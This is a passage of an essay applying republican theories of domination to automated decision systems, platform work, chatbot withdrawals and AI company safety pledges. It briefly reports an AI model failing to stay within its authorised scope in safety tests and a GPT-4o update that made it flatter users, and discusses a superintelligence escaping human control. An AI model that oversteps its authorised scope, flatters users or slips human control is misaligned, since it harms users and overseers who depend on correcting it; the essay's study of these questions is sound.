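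Someone who cared only about money should value the two lotteries equally, because she had been indifferent between the arrangements they came from. Most people placed a higher value on the lottery based on handing over the decision, so they had evidently demanded extra money for letting the other person decide.

This comes close to isolating what Mara still lacks when she has a forecast, since the payments and odds stay the same and only the decider changes. But the volunteers were also deciding someone else's earnings, so they may have enjoyed having power over another person. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel tried to separate these motives in a later experiment, *Freedom, Power and Interference* (2014). They found that people's dislike of others interfering in their outcomes mattered more than a taste for power or for choosing. That is encouraging for republicans, but Carter and Kramer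 could accept every result and reply that people will pay for many things besides freedom, including the satisfaction of not being told what to do.

### Being free and feeling free

If Pettit is right about what domination is, none of these studies could show whether Mara is dominated. Cécile Laborde explains why in *Being Free, Feeling Free*. For republicans, feeling unfree is neither necessary nor sufficient for being unfree. A slave who doesn't know he is a slave is still unfree, and a free person doesn't become unfree by mistakenly believing she is a slave. Pettit adds that a dominated person may be too brave or defiant to feel fear, and that an undominated person may be fearful because she is timid. On this view, Dan would dominate the couriers in version 5 just as much if they slept well, flattered nobody and never thought about his power.

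On this view, the studies measure the harms of domination. They can show whether advance notice improves sleep, and so whether it is worthwhile for a city to require it, but better sleep cannot show that a manager has lost his arbitrary power.

The evidence bears more directly on the other views. If late changes became less common because managers became less likely to make them, workers became freer by Carter and Kramer's measure. Lovett requires rules to be effective, so it should matter to him that many Seattle workers still lacked the notice the law required. Because Kolodny thinks subordination exists only if the people involved register it, a good survey of fear and deference at the depot could help show whether Dan subordinates his couriers, as well as how much they suffer from it.

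Laborde also makes an exception to the republican rule about feelings. The exception applies to societies where the law formally protects everyone but prejudice makes that protection patchy. When a police officer mistreats a black man, his colleagues may or may not cover for him, and a woman who reports a sexual assault may or may not get a fair hearing. Laborde calls this contingent domination, because the wrongdoer's power depends on who is present and what they will tolerate. She argues that people's freedom in such cases depends partly on how likely others are to back the wrongdoer.

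Official statistics are a poor guide to that likelihood. The average citizen's risk is weak evidence of the risk to a young black man in a particular neighbourhood, and it is hard to decide which group's figures apply to him. The people who live with the risk often know more, from their own experience and that of people they trust. Laborde therefore thinks that a warranted feeling of being unfree can be part of what makes someone unfree, provided that other people can examine the evidence behind the feeling and that the evidence isn't false.

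Her argument is about race and gender, but a badly enforced workplace rule raises a similar problem. Suppose the referee in version 3 sometimes sides with Dan whatever the rule says, and does so more often when the courier is an immigrant. The firm's records show few violations, because few couriers complain. Mara, an immigrant herself, has heard from three colleagues how their complaints ended and is afraid to make one. A survey that recorded only her fear would show how Dan's power harms her. A researcher who also asked why she was afraid, and checked her reasons, would learn something about whether the referee constrains him.

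## Whether AI systems reduce arbitrary power or hold it

A referee who sides with Dan regardless of the rule has the discretion that version 3 should have removed. Mara's firm could replace the referee with software that checks whether she worked her Sunday and then releases or cuts her shifts. Dan's opinion of her would not affect the result.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that republicans should welcome changes of this kind, at least in government. Their argument covers any system that replaces human discretion in applying the law, from a camera that tickets drivers for running red lights to a machine-learning model used to detect tax fraud. Such a model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

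### Taking the decision away from the official

Someone has to decide whether a law covers a particular case. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of police officers who may search people on "reasonable suspicion". The phrase is vague, so the authorities often defer to the officer's reading of it. Pettit thinks such discretion is harmless if citizens can contest the decision, have good reason to trust the officer, share control of the law equally and can accept the reasons behind it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then, anyone an officer decides to search is subject to that officer's will. They add that trust in the police is hard to secure.

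Some argue that software can't dominate anyone, as Pettit defines the term, because it has no will or intentions. They add that it leaves no room for discretion, so the result no longer depends on which official takes the case, and people can plan around that result if the system is transparent enough. It also has no moods and doesn't respond to flattery, so nobody needs to defer to it. Hayek approved of choosing jurors by lot for much the same reason.

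One objection is that software does what its owners set it up to do. Sparks and Jayaram answer that general rules set in advance are still better than a ruler deciding each case, and they quote Lovett on the benefits of public rules. But they accept that this wouldn't satisfy Pettit, so they add conditions. The people's representatives, or officials acting for them, should introduce the system. The system should give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. Citizens should be able to contest its decisions by appealing to a person or another automated system.

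They describe a bank that fails all these conditions. Citizens had no say in choosing the bank's officials, who install a program to decide who gets a loan. Customers can't contest the decisions, and the program relies on reasons that some of them couldn't accept. The program therefore carries out the will of its creators.

Dan could automate version 2 in an afternoon. His program would cut the shifts of every courier who refused a Sunday, without malice or favouritism, until he rewrote it. The program would have no will of its own, but Dan would still hold power through it, just as a landowner who sets a mantrap has power over the people who cross his wood. Automation protects Mara only if Dan can't alter or overrule the program, and an honest referee would give her the same protection. The program's advantage is that nobody can charm or bribe it.

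Even a well-designed program would take some influence away from the people subject to it. Sparks and Jayaram point out that citizens can blame and resent an official, and that officials' sensitivity to this gives citizens some influence over how the law applies to them. They suggest that formal rights may not replace this influence, and imagine a marriage in which the partners share every decision and can contest it, but never blame each other. They think something essential would be missing, though they aren't sure that the same is true of a whole society. Dan might spare a courier because he would be ashamed to face her on Monday. His shame is a weak check, since it depends on his conscience, but a program removes it and lets him say that the system made the decision.

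### The people behind the system

In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) examines a similar loan program and sees more domination in it. Maas borrows the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's idea that a person has power over anyone who needs his action to reach a goal. Someone who wants to buy a house needs the bank's approval, and the bank uses the program to decide whether to give it. The buyer therefore depends on the managers, programmers and bank staff who shaped the program, though she will probably never meet them.

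Suppose a bank rejected most earlier loan applicants from one postal code. Its lending program may learn to reject new applicants from there, and the pattern will grow stronger if the bank later trains the program on those rejections. A rejected applicant can't tell why she was turned down, and the programmers may not be able to tell her either, because they never wrote a rule about postal codes. Maas objects that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. The domination is milder if the applicant can try another bank, if she only wanted some spare cash, or if the bank makes one person answerable for everything the program does.

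Maas goes further, arguing that potential innovators dominate everyone in a digital society because regulation comes only after a new technology does. This seems too broad. Pettit replied to Simpson that a power someone already has is different from one that may arise, and any power of a company that nobody has founded yet is of the second kind. The applicant's complaint about the bank doesn't depend on Maas's broader claim.

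In *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025), the powerful actors are the companies that run social media and online advertising. Hamilton's strongest case is TikTok. When he wrote, many people in the United States feared that its Chinese owner, ByteDance, might promote or bury content in ways that harm American users. Hamilton thinks the company's ability to do this without answering to those users makes them unfree, even if it never does so.

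In a weaker example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browsing window because advertisements for rings might otherwise follow him onto other devices and spoil the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master, and says that a theory of freedom as non-interference would overlook his unfreedom. But Carter and Kramer can count this as unfreedom, since the man can't both browse normally and be sure of keeping his secret. Hamilton also follows Pettit in objecting only to interference that is more or less intentional, and presumably nobody at the advertising company intended to spoil the surprise.

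He has a better answer to people who say that users can simply leave. Someone who wanted to escape Google's data collection would have to give up email and document storage that many jobs require. A person who left social media would still live under politicians whom voters chose partly under its influence.

Hamilton gives companies some credit for buttons that let users reject a kind of post or ask an app not to track them. He calls this antipower, Pettit's word for power that weaker people can use against stronger ones. But if a company can remove the button in its next update, users have this power only with the company's permission. Pettit requires that people's influence not depend on such permission, so by his standard these buttons should count for little.

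Computing systems can also strengthen a power that someone already has. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives the example of a car lease. When a borrower missed a payment, the bank had to chase her for the money and didn't always get it. If the contract runs as software, the car stops working until she pays. Lazar points out that a more certain penalty affects her decisions just as a heavier one would.

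Automation would strengthen Dan's threat in the same way. He can demand twice as much of Mara if he punishes every refusal as he can if he punishes only half, and a program would never miss one. The consistency that Sparks and Jayaram count in favour of automation can therefore make a threat more effective.

Lazar holds that people who exercise power must have good aims, follow fair procedures, and have the authority to exercise it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials wanted phone apps that would trace the contacts of infected people. The apps could work properly on most phones only by using a system that Apple and Google had designed. The companies chose a version that protected privacy but couldn't support human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they weighed privacy and health correctly, but he objects that the public health authorities of democratic countries should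 have made that choice.

### A baseless rule applied without exception

Creel and Hellman (2022) explain in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* how an automated decision can be consistent and still be arbitrary. A person who calls a decision arbitrary may mean that it was unpredictable, unconstrained by rules, or senseless. An algorithm is a set of rules, so the second complaint seldom applies, but those rules can be senseless.

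This often happens because a machine-learning model has learned a coincidental pattern in its training data, which researchers call overfitting. One system seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the scanner in the ambulance stamped on its images. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance. Creel and Hellman imagine a hiring model whose training data includes a few graduates of Williams College, all of them terrible employees. The model might then reject every Williams graduate, however well qualified.

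A graduate who discovered this could predict her rejection perfectly but couldn't prevent it, because she can't change where she studied. Mara is better off in version 2, where she at least knows how to keep her shifts.

By Lovett's 2010 definition, the employer's power is arbitrary while the criterion stays hidden in the model, because the criterion isn't common knowledge. If a law made employers publish their criteria and stick to them, a published ban on Williams graduates would make that power less arbitrary, even though the ban would be as senseless as before.

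Creel and Hellman doubt that a senseless rule wrongs the people it excludes. A borrower who complains that a bank's model is bad at picking borrowers is in effect claiming that the bank owes it to her to pursue its own profits efficiently, and they can't see why it would. They allow that she might have a claim if the bank had promised to use certain criteria or had invited her to rely on them. A republican can accept all this and still object that the bank was free to use any criterion it liked and that the borrower couldn't challenge its choice.

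Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem begins when many employers use the same model. They report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 used a single screening service, HireVue. If ten firms each mistakenly reject one good applicant in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, they reject the same applicants, so the chance is one in ten.

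Having several suppliers may not help, because they may train their models on the same data. Medical models in the United States, for instance, draw disproportionately on patients from California, Massachusetts and New York. Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness to such systems. This would make each decision harder to predict but would give a rejected applicant a better chance elsewhere. It might even weaken Dan's power over Mara, who depends on him largely because other jobs are hard to get.

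### When the subject has no forecast

Consistency doesn't guarantee that Mara can predict what a system will do. Suppose the scheduling program decides whether to cut her shifts from ten yes-or-no facts about her week, such as whether she worked the Sunday, started late or turned down a parcel. Those facts can combine in 1,024 ways. Even if the program always treats the same combination the same way, she sees only 52 results a year, covering at most about 5% of the combinations. She might spot a simple pattern, but the program may not follow one. If the firm retrains the program every month, she sees only four or five results before the pattern can change.

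The firm can predict the program's results far better than she can, because it can test the program on as many invented couriers as it likes. Publishing the formula would narrow this gap. But Maas notes that a dictator may be open about how he will use his authority, and his subjects still can't make him serve their interests.

People at the firm or its supplier still have the discretion that Dan has lost. They choose the model's objective, which past cases it learns from, when to retrain it and whether a manager may overrule it. The model might learn that cutting hours after refusals keeps Sundays covered. Then nobody decided to punish Mara, and perhaps nobody knows that the program is doing it. The firm still knows that it controls her shifts, so it seems to meet Pettit's condition that a dominator be aware of his power. The firm can leave the program running or switch it off as it pleases.

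Lazar thinks an AI system may itself hold power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for its designers to control it effectively. The system would have to be able to affect someone substantially and to act differently than it does, but it wouldn't have to be conscious or morally responsible. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples.

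Chatbots seem a less clear case of AI systems holding power than Lazar suggests, because their developers can retrain or withdraw them. But the ability to withdraw a chatbot does not give developers control over what it tells each of its millions of users. Sparks and Jayaram would have to reconsider their argument if Lazar were right and such systems also had something like a will. They concede in a footnote that people could then direct blame and resentment at the system, though they consider this possibility remote from present concerns.

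### Promises that a developer can withdraw

Companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to limit what they do with them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* covered the change that month. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

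The old pledge was public, so people could use it to forecast what the company would do. But the company had written it and could withdraw it, much as Dan could drop a habit he had pinned to the noticeboard. A company that breaks a public promise may lose some trust, which constrains it somewhat. But that constraint may not be resilient in Lovett's sense, because a company is most likely to want to escape its pledge when a rival is close behind, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in those circumstances.

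A likelihood theorist would say that the pledge reduced domination to the extent that Anthropic was likely to keep it, and would now revise their estimate of that likelihood. On Lovett's 2010 position, self-restraint by the powerful can't reduce domination, so neither making the pledge nor dropping it changed how dominated anyone was.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The auditor is a little like the referee in version 3 and might uncover things a company would rather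 hide. But Mara's referee would be little use to her if Dan could leave the scheme whenever he disliked a ruling.

European law gives outsiders more power over the companies. Hamilton cites the Digital Markets Act, which limits how large platforms gather and use data. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under that law. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under the version adopted in 2024, the Commission could begin fining violators in August 2026. The Act doesn't include Anthropic's old pledge, but developers can't cancel their duties under it by publishing a new policy.

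Other duties in the Act would matter more to someone like Mara. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for managing workers and for judging whether people should get loans. These duties don't apply yet because an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The postponement shows that legislators can also go back on their promises. A developer can't on its own postpone the law, but it can try to persuade the people who write it. Maas repeats a report that OpenAI persuaded the European Parliament to keep ChatGPT out of the high-risk class while the Act was still a draft. Employees of AI companies also often help write the technical standards that specify what such duties require. Blunt's objection about arbitrary power in rule-making applies to the extent that companies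 choose the rules that will bind them.

Maas also criticises the Act for leaving developers to decide whether to consult the people their systems affect. One passage tells them to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant". Maas would instead require every project to include an independent person to advise on whom to consult and check that developers take the answers into account. That would make it harder for a developer to ignore Mara, though it wouldn't give her a vote.

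### A friendly superintelligence

All these checks assume that somebody could still stop the system. In *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* (2024), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that people could not stop. Many researchers who worry about such a system hope to make it friendly, so that it keeps taking human interests into account. Sparrow uses Pettit's theory to argue that a friendly superintelligence would still dominate people.

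1. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests.
2. Its friendliness would affect how it used this power, but it would still have the power.
3. Anyone who lives under such a power is unfree, even if the powerful party is kind.
4. So people would be unfree under a friendly superintelligence, much like the pets of a kind owner.

Sparrow concludes that if AI research really might produce a superintelligence, people should think again about doing that research at all.

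Kramer would reject the third step, as he does for the gentle giant. On the likelihood view, a system that would almost certainly never interfere would barely reduce anyone's freedom and might increase it. A friendly superintelligence that cured illnesses and prevented violence could give people many more options than they have now. Sparrow can answer that people would have these options by the system's permission.

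The likelihood view supports building such a system only if people can be very sure that it will stay friendly. If there were a 1% chance each year that it would turn against them, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 63%, and nobody could undo the result. Kramer's advice to stop people from accumulating the power to oppress seems to apply to machines too. Until someone builds a superintelligence, Pettit would also treat its power as something that might arise, and would worry about that power in proportion to how likely it is to arise.

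Current systems don't offer the assurance that the case depends on. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had postponed the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

If engineers could guarantee that an AI system would never act against people, it might still have the power to do so. They might go further and make it unable to, even if it came to want to. Pettit accepts that an inner obstacle can remove a person's power to interfere, so he might accept that this limit removes the system's power. But if the company that built the system could lift the limit, everyone would depend on the company instead.

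If nobody could lift the restriction, people would live under terms that no one could amend. Blunt and Lovett disagree about a code of that kind, and presumably would here too. The control view instead requires that the people living under the system be able to change its terms together and make it obey the change. The system would then be more like the sailors who tied Ulysses to the mast on his orders than like a master, but people would have to keep control over something much cleverer than themselves.

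## People who adapt to AI systems whose terms can change

Millions of people depend on AI systems that a company can alter overnight. Drivers who work through an app learn which hours pay best, freelancers learn what seems to raise their scores, and people who talk to a chatbot every evening learn how it usually answers. When the company changes the system, some of what they learned stops being true.

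### Freelancers who could not find the criteria

In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied freelancers who had very little information from the start, because their online labour platform kept secret the workings of the algorithm that scored them. The platform had introduced the algorithm to distinguish good freelancers from mediocre ones. Rahman spent more than three years interviewing people, reading archived material and observing the platform as a registered user.

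Earlier research had mostly looked at evaluations with published criteria, which people can change their conduct to meet. These freelancers also felt controlled by their score, but they couldn't identify the criteria they had to meet. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others did less on the platform. Their reactions depended on how successful they were, how much they needed the platform for work, and whether their scores had recently fallen. Rahman calls this kind of control an "invisible cage", in which people can't predict the criteria for success or changes to them. In his later book, *Inside the Invisible Cage* (2024), he argues that employers can use algorithms to change the rules without notice, explanation or recourse.

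In version 2, Mara knows exactly what Dan punishes, but a freelancer whose score drops from 96 to 88 can't tell whether a client complained, she turned down too many invitations, or the platform changed the formula. Experimenting will help her only if the formula stays the same long enough for her to see the result. The secrecy also hurts the platform, because it can't use rewards to encourage particular behavior if freelancers don't know what it rewards, and some of them respond by using the platform less.

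### What Uber drivers had learned

Uber's pay system for British drivers used to be much easier to understand. Pay depended on the distance and duration of each trip, and Uber kept a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, starting in London. It now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip, based on the time, the place, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors it doesn't disclose.

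In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared drivers' work before and after the change. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use their legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. 258 drivers contributed records covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers also met the researchers to discuss what was worth measuring.

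| | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, leaving out waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare (median) | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber keeps from each hour a driver is on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after it. Drivers still have to cover fuel, insurance and repairs out of this pay. The researchers don't mention adjusting the bottom row for inflation, so rising prices may explain part of that increase. Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

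Uber's average share stayed at 25%, as the company had claimed. But Uber took more from expensive trips, sometimes over half the fare, and lost money on others. Drivers couldn't see this because Uber had stopped showing them what passengers paid and forbade them to ask. Uber has since begun to disclose a weekly average, which doesn't show this variation.

Binns and colleagues are cautious about saying what caused the fall in pay, because their volunteers may have had more complaints than other drivers, and passenger demand and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. They can show how Uber divides fares under dynamic pricing, but not how much drivers would have earned without it.

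They also tried to measure whether a driver's experience was still useful. They trained a statistical model on trips from one year to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as its length and the time of day, and then tested the model on trips from another year. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative score means it did worse.

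| Model trained on trips from | Tested on trips from | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' older knowledge may no longer help them, and say that data from before 2022 is consistently bad at predicting pay in 2023 and 2024. But a model trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, even though 2019 data had failed to predict 2020, when the pandemic caused widespread disruption. So the extreme figure for 2023 is poor evidence of how much knowledge drivers lost.

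As the last row shows, after a year under the new system, a model could predict the next year's pay about as well as models had before the change. Dynamic pricing is therefore more like a new manager with settled habits that nobody has learned yet than like Dan's random cuts in version 1. Drivers can learn the pricing patterns in time, as the researchers acknowledge, but an individual driver has far fewer trips to learn from than the model did, and Uber can change the patterns again once she has learned them.

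Drivers see the pay before they accept a trip, but they have more trouble predicting which hours and places will bring good offers and what they will lose by refusing one. One driver at the session wondered whether the app had stopped sending him trips because he had just rejected two, and concluded, "I'd better accept whether it suits me or not". This is an example of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, and his expectation would influence him even if Uber ignored refusals. It is unclear from the records whether he was right. Drivers whose pay had held up tended to accept only slightly more trips.

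American evidence on pay comes from *FairFare* (2025), a project that gathers drivers' records to help labour organisers. In 76,625 rides by 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024, passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 plus $2.82 in tips. Fees account for part of the gap, and the average covers several pricing systems, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. Drivers could still use the figures. According to Binns and colleagues, the project influenced a Colorado law that makes platforms tell drivers the fare and distance before they accept a ride.

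### How adapting can strengthen the firm

Computer scientists use the term "strategic classification" for cases where people change their features to get a better decision. Moritz Hardt and three colleagues analyse it as a game in *Strategic Classification* (2016). A decision-maker publishes a rule for sorting people, and each person then decides whether changing her features is worth it. A bank that rewards people for holding several accounts, for example, will soon have customers who open accounts they don't need. Once the bank publishes its rule, the rule may sort people badly even if it used to work well.

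Suppose Mara's firm gives full shifts to couriers who accept at least 80% of the parcels its app offers, and all ten couriers accept exactly 80%. The shifts are worth 200 a week to each of them. Accepting more means taking heavy or distant parcels. Each extra percentage point costs a flexible courier 10 a week, so she would add up to 20 points to keep her shifts. Each point costs a courier who has to collect children from school 45 a week, so she would add 4 points (180) but not 5 (225).

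Another measure shows how much the firm gains from this. *Performative Power* (2022) introduces the term in its title for a firm's ability to steer a population, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out the definition formally. It requires a list of people, a set of actions the firm could take, and a way of measuring how far a person's behaviour would move under each action. Performative power is then the largest average movement the firm could cause:

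P = max over f in F of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here F is the set of actions, N is the number of people, z(u) is person u's current behaviour, z_f(u) is what she would do if the firm took action f, and E is the expected value. In the example, the firm's actions are the thresholds from 80% to 95%, and the distance is the change in a courier's acceptance rate. A courier who finds the threshold too burdensome stays at 80% and loses her shifts.

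| Couriers | Average movement at a threshold of 84% | Average movement at 95% | Performative power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten flexible | 4 points | 15 points | 15 |
| Five flexible, five with children to collect | 4 points | 7.5 points | 7.5 |
| Ten with children to collect | 4 points | 0 points | 4 |

The firm has the most power over the couriers who adapt best. If none of them could reach 95%, setting the threshold there would only result in the firm cutting everyone's shifts. Ten flexible couriers can all reach it, and each puts up with 150 a week of extra trouble to keep what she already had. Each is right to adapt once the threshold is 95%, but the firm has a reason to set it that high because it can count on them to adapt. In the mixed group, the five who adapt may also make it practical for the firm to cut the shifts of the five who can't.

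*Performative Power* reports the same relationship in a general model, where the firm's power depends on how much people are willing to invest in changing their features. A monopoly has the most power if it can personalise its decisions. By personalising its demands, Mara's firm could require 95% from the flexible couriers and 84% from the others. The average movement in the mixed group would rise from 7.5 points to 9.5, and nobody would lose her shifts. Uber's chief executive described a similar aim to investors in 2024 as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

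Competition, by contrast, reduces a firm's power. *Performative Power* shows that two firms can be enough to bring it to zero if their services are perfect substitutes. If another firm in town offered Mara the same work at 80%, she would have no reason to accept heavier parcels from this one. If changing firms cost her 30, she would accept 3 extra points if she were flexible and none if she had to collect her daughter.

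Performative power measures how much a firm could change people's behaviour, including in ways it never has. In that respect it resembles Pettit's account, but it doesn't measure domination, because a traffic app that sends drivers around a flooded road changes what many people do and wrongs none of them. The measure also helps show why the firm need not study Mara closely to make its forecasts. A firm with little performative power can do no better than learn from how couriers behave now, while a firm with a lot of it can set a threshold and know that they will be at 95% next month.

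### Explanations for planning and for contesting

Even if knowing the threshold makes Mara easier to influence, Rahman's freelancers show why not knowing it would be worse for her. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue those interests within an institution. Her argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people can't easily avoid, and Mara's job is similar enough for the argument to apply.

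Explanations can help people advocate for themselves by letting them plan or contest decisions, and a company can support one while neglecting the other. To plan, Mara only needs to know in advance which conduct leads to which result, such as "Couriers below 95% lose their shifts." To contest a decision, she needs to know why it went against her and what would count as a mistake or an unfair reason. For example, the program may have counted two parcels that she refused because her brakes had failed. She also needs someone who will listen and can change the result. Mara uses an explanation for planning to comply, which adds to the firm's performative power, while an explanation for contesting gives her some power over the firm if the person who hears her can overrule the program.

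A case in Italy shows why information that helps people plan may not be enough. Deliveroo ranked its riders partly by reliability and let higher-ranked riders book shifts earlier. Riders who cancelled too late dropped in the ranking. In December 2020 a court in Bologna held that this was discriminatory, because the system treated a rider who had fallen ill or gone on strike like one who simply hadn't turned up. Riders who knew the rule could plan around it by working while ill, but they needed a way to challenge it, which a trade union provided by bringing the case.

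The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, deals with both uses. It applies to companies that organise people's work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. It would probably cover Mara's firm if customers order through the firm's app and software assigns the parcels, but it wouldn't if Dan arranges everything himself with a telephone and a wall chart.

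The directive requires platforms to tell workers which main factors their automated systems consider, how much each factor matters, and the grounds for suspending accounts or refusing pay. Platforms must provide this information by the first working day, on request, and before any change that affects working conditions. But the directive sets no minimum notice period for changes. Under this provision alone, a platform could announce a new threshold on Monday evening and apply it on Tuesday morning. Seattle, by contrast, requires two weeks' notice of a work schedule.

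The provisions on contesting decisions are firmer. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person with the authority to discuss it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her.

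Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or changing them substantially, but they don't need anyone's agreement. Those with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to advise the representatives. Platforms must also give workers a way to contact each other privately, and may not monitor what they say there. This duty may matter as much as consultation. Lovett and Pettit think that people can resist together only if each knows the others will join in, and couriers who never meet have little chance of finding that out.

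Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to an EUobserver count reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) counted eight countries that had not published a draft. One was Germany, where the upper house of parliament had passed a non-binding resolution in September asking the government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

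Delay matters because a directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their country passes a law to carry it out. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in carrying out a directive on whistle-blowers. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the platform-work directive, and Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken it. Passing a law may not help everywhere, either. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive to reduce protections in other areas of labour law, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The directive forbids states to use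 it as grounds for lowering platform workers' protection, but Rainone's concern is for workers in other trades.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Mara's sister Ana keeps the books for several small shops. In 2024 she began using GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, to draft letters to clients, and she worked out which instructions produced the tone she wanted. After a year she was also talking to it most evenings about her divorce.

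Unlike Ana's case, the case of GPT-4o is real. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users protested. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again, and within a week they could. He promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which is still many people because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

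In a 2026 paper, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the 2025 "#Keep4o" protest. Some users who posted had built GPT-4o into their work, while others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that being denied a choice did much to turn private disappointment into a collective protest about rights. People who post about a grievance aren't typical users, so the paper can't show how common these feelings were. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

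A change to a familiar chatbot can hurt users even when the company keeps the chatbot's name and face. In 2023 the AI companion app Replika stopped its companions from having erotic conversations. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that many users felt their companion had become someone else and mourned the loss.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI dominated Ana than whether Dan dominates Mara. OpenAI owed Ana no particular model, and she could have switched to a rival's chatbot the same evening, as the baker's customer can go to another shop. For her letters, switching would have meant a few annoying days of rewriting instructions. But she had no real substitute for her evening conversations, because OpenAI had not released the model's weights, the numerical parameters another company would need to run it. By Lovett's test, she had become more dependent with every month that she kept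 up the habit.

OpenAI can also change a model without withdrawing it. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily, and the company reversed it within days. A user who relied on the model's opinion of a business plan then would have had no reason to suspect that its standards had changed. Such a change is closer to what Pettit counts as interference, because it can mislead people about their options, although OpenAI didn't intend the flattery.

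Keeping a model unchanged isn't always good for its users. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o contributed to relatives' suicides. If a model is dangerous to some of the people most attached to it, a right to keep it forever would preserve their habits but leave them at risk.

### Published documents about how models behave

Ana might be able to rely on more than habit, because the largest developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's most basic rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. It also includes many default behaviours that developers or users can change. This ranking helps with prediction because a developer can see which behaviours she may alter and which she can't.

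Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It acknowledges that rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to check. But it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, because rules can't anticipate every situation and may do harm when followed rigidly. It keeps absolute rules against a few dangerous actions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. It also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Ana would then predict Claude's behaviour roughly as she would predict that of a decent, sensible person. She would often be right, but when she was wrong, she couldn't point to a rule that Claude had broken.

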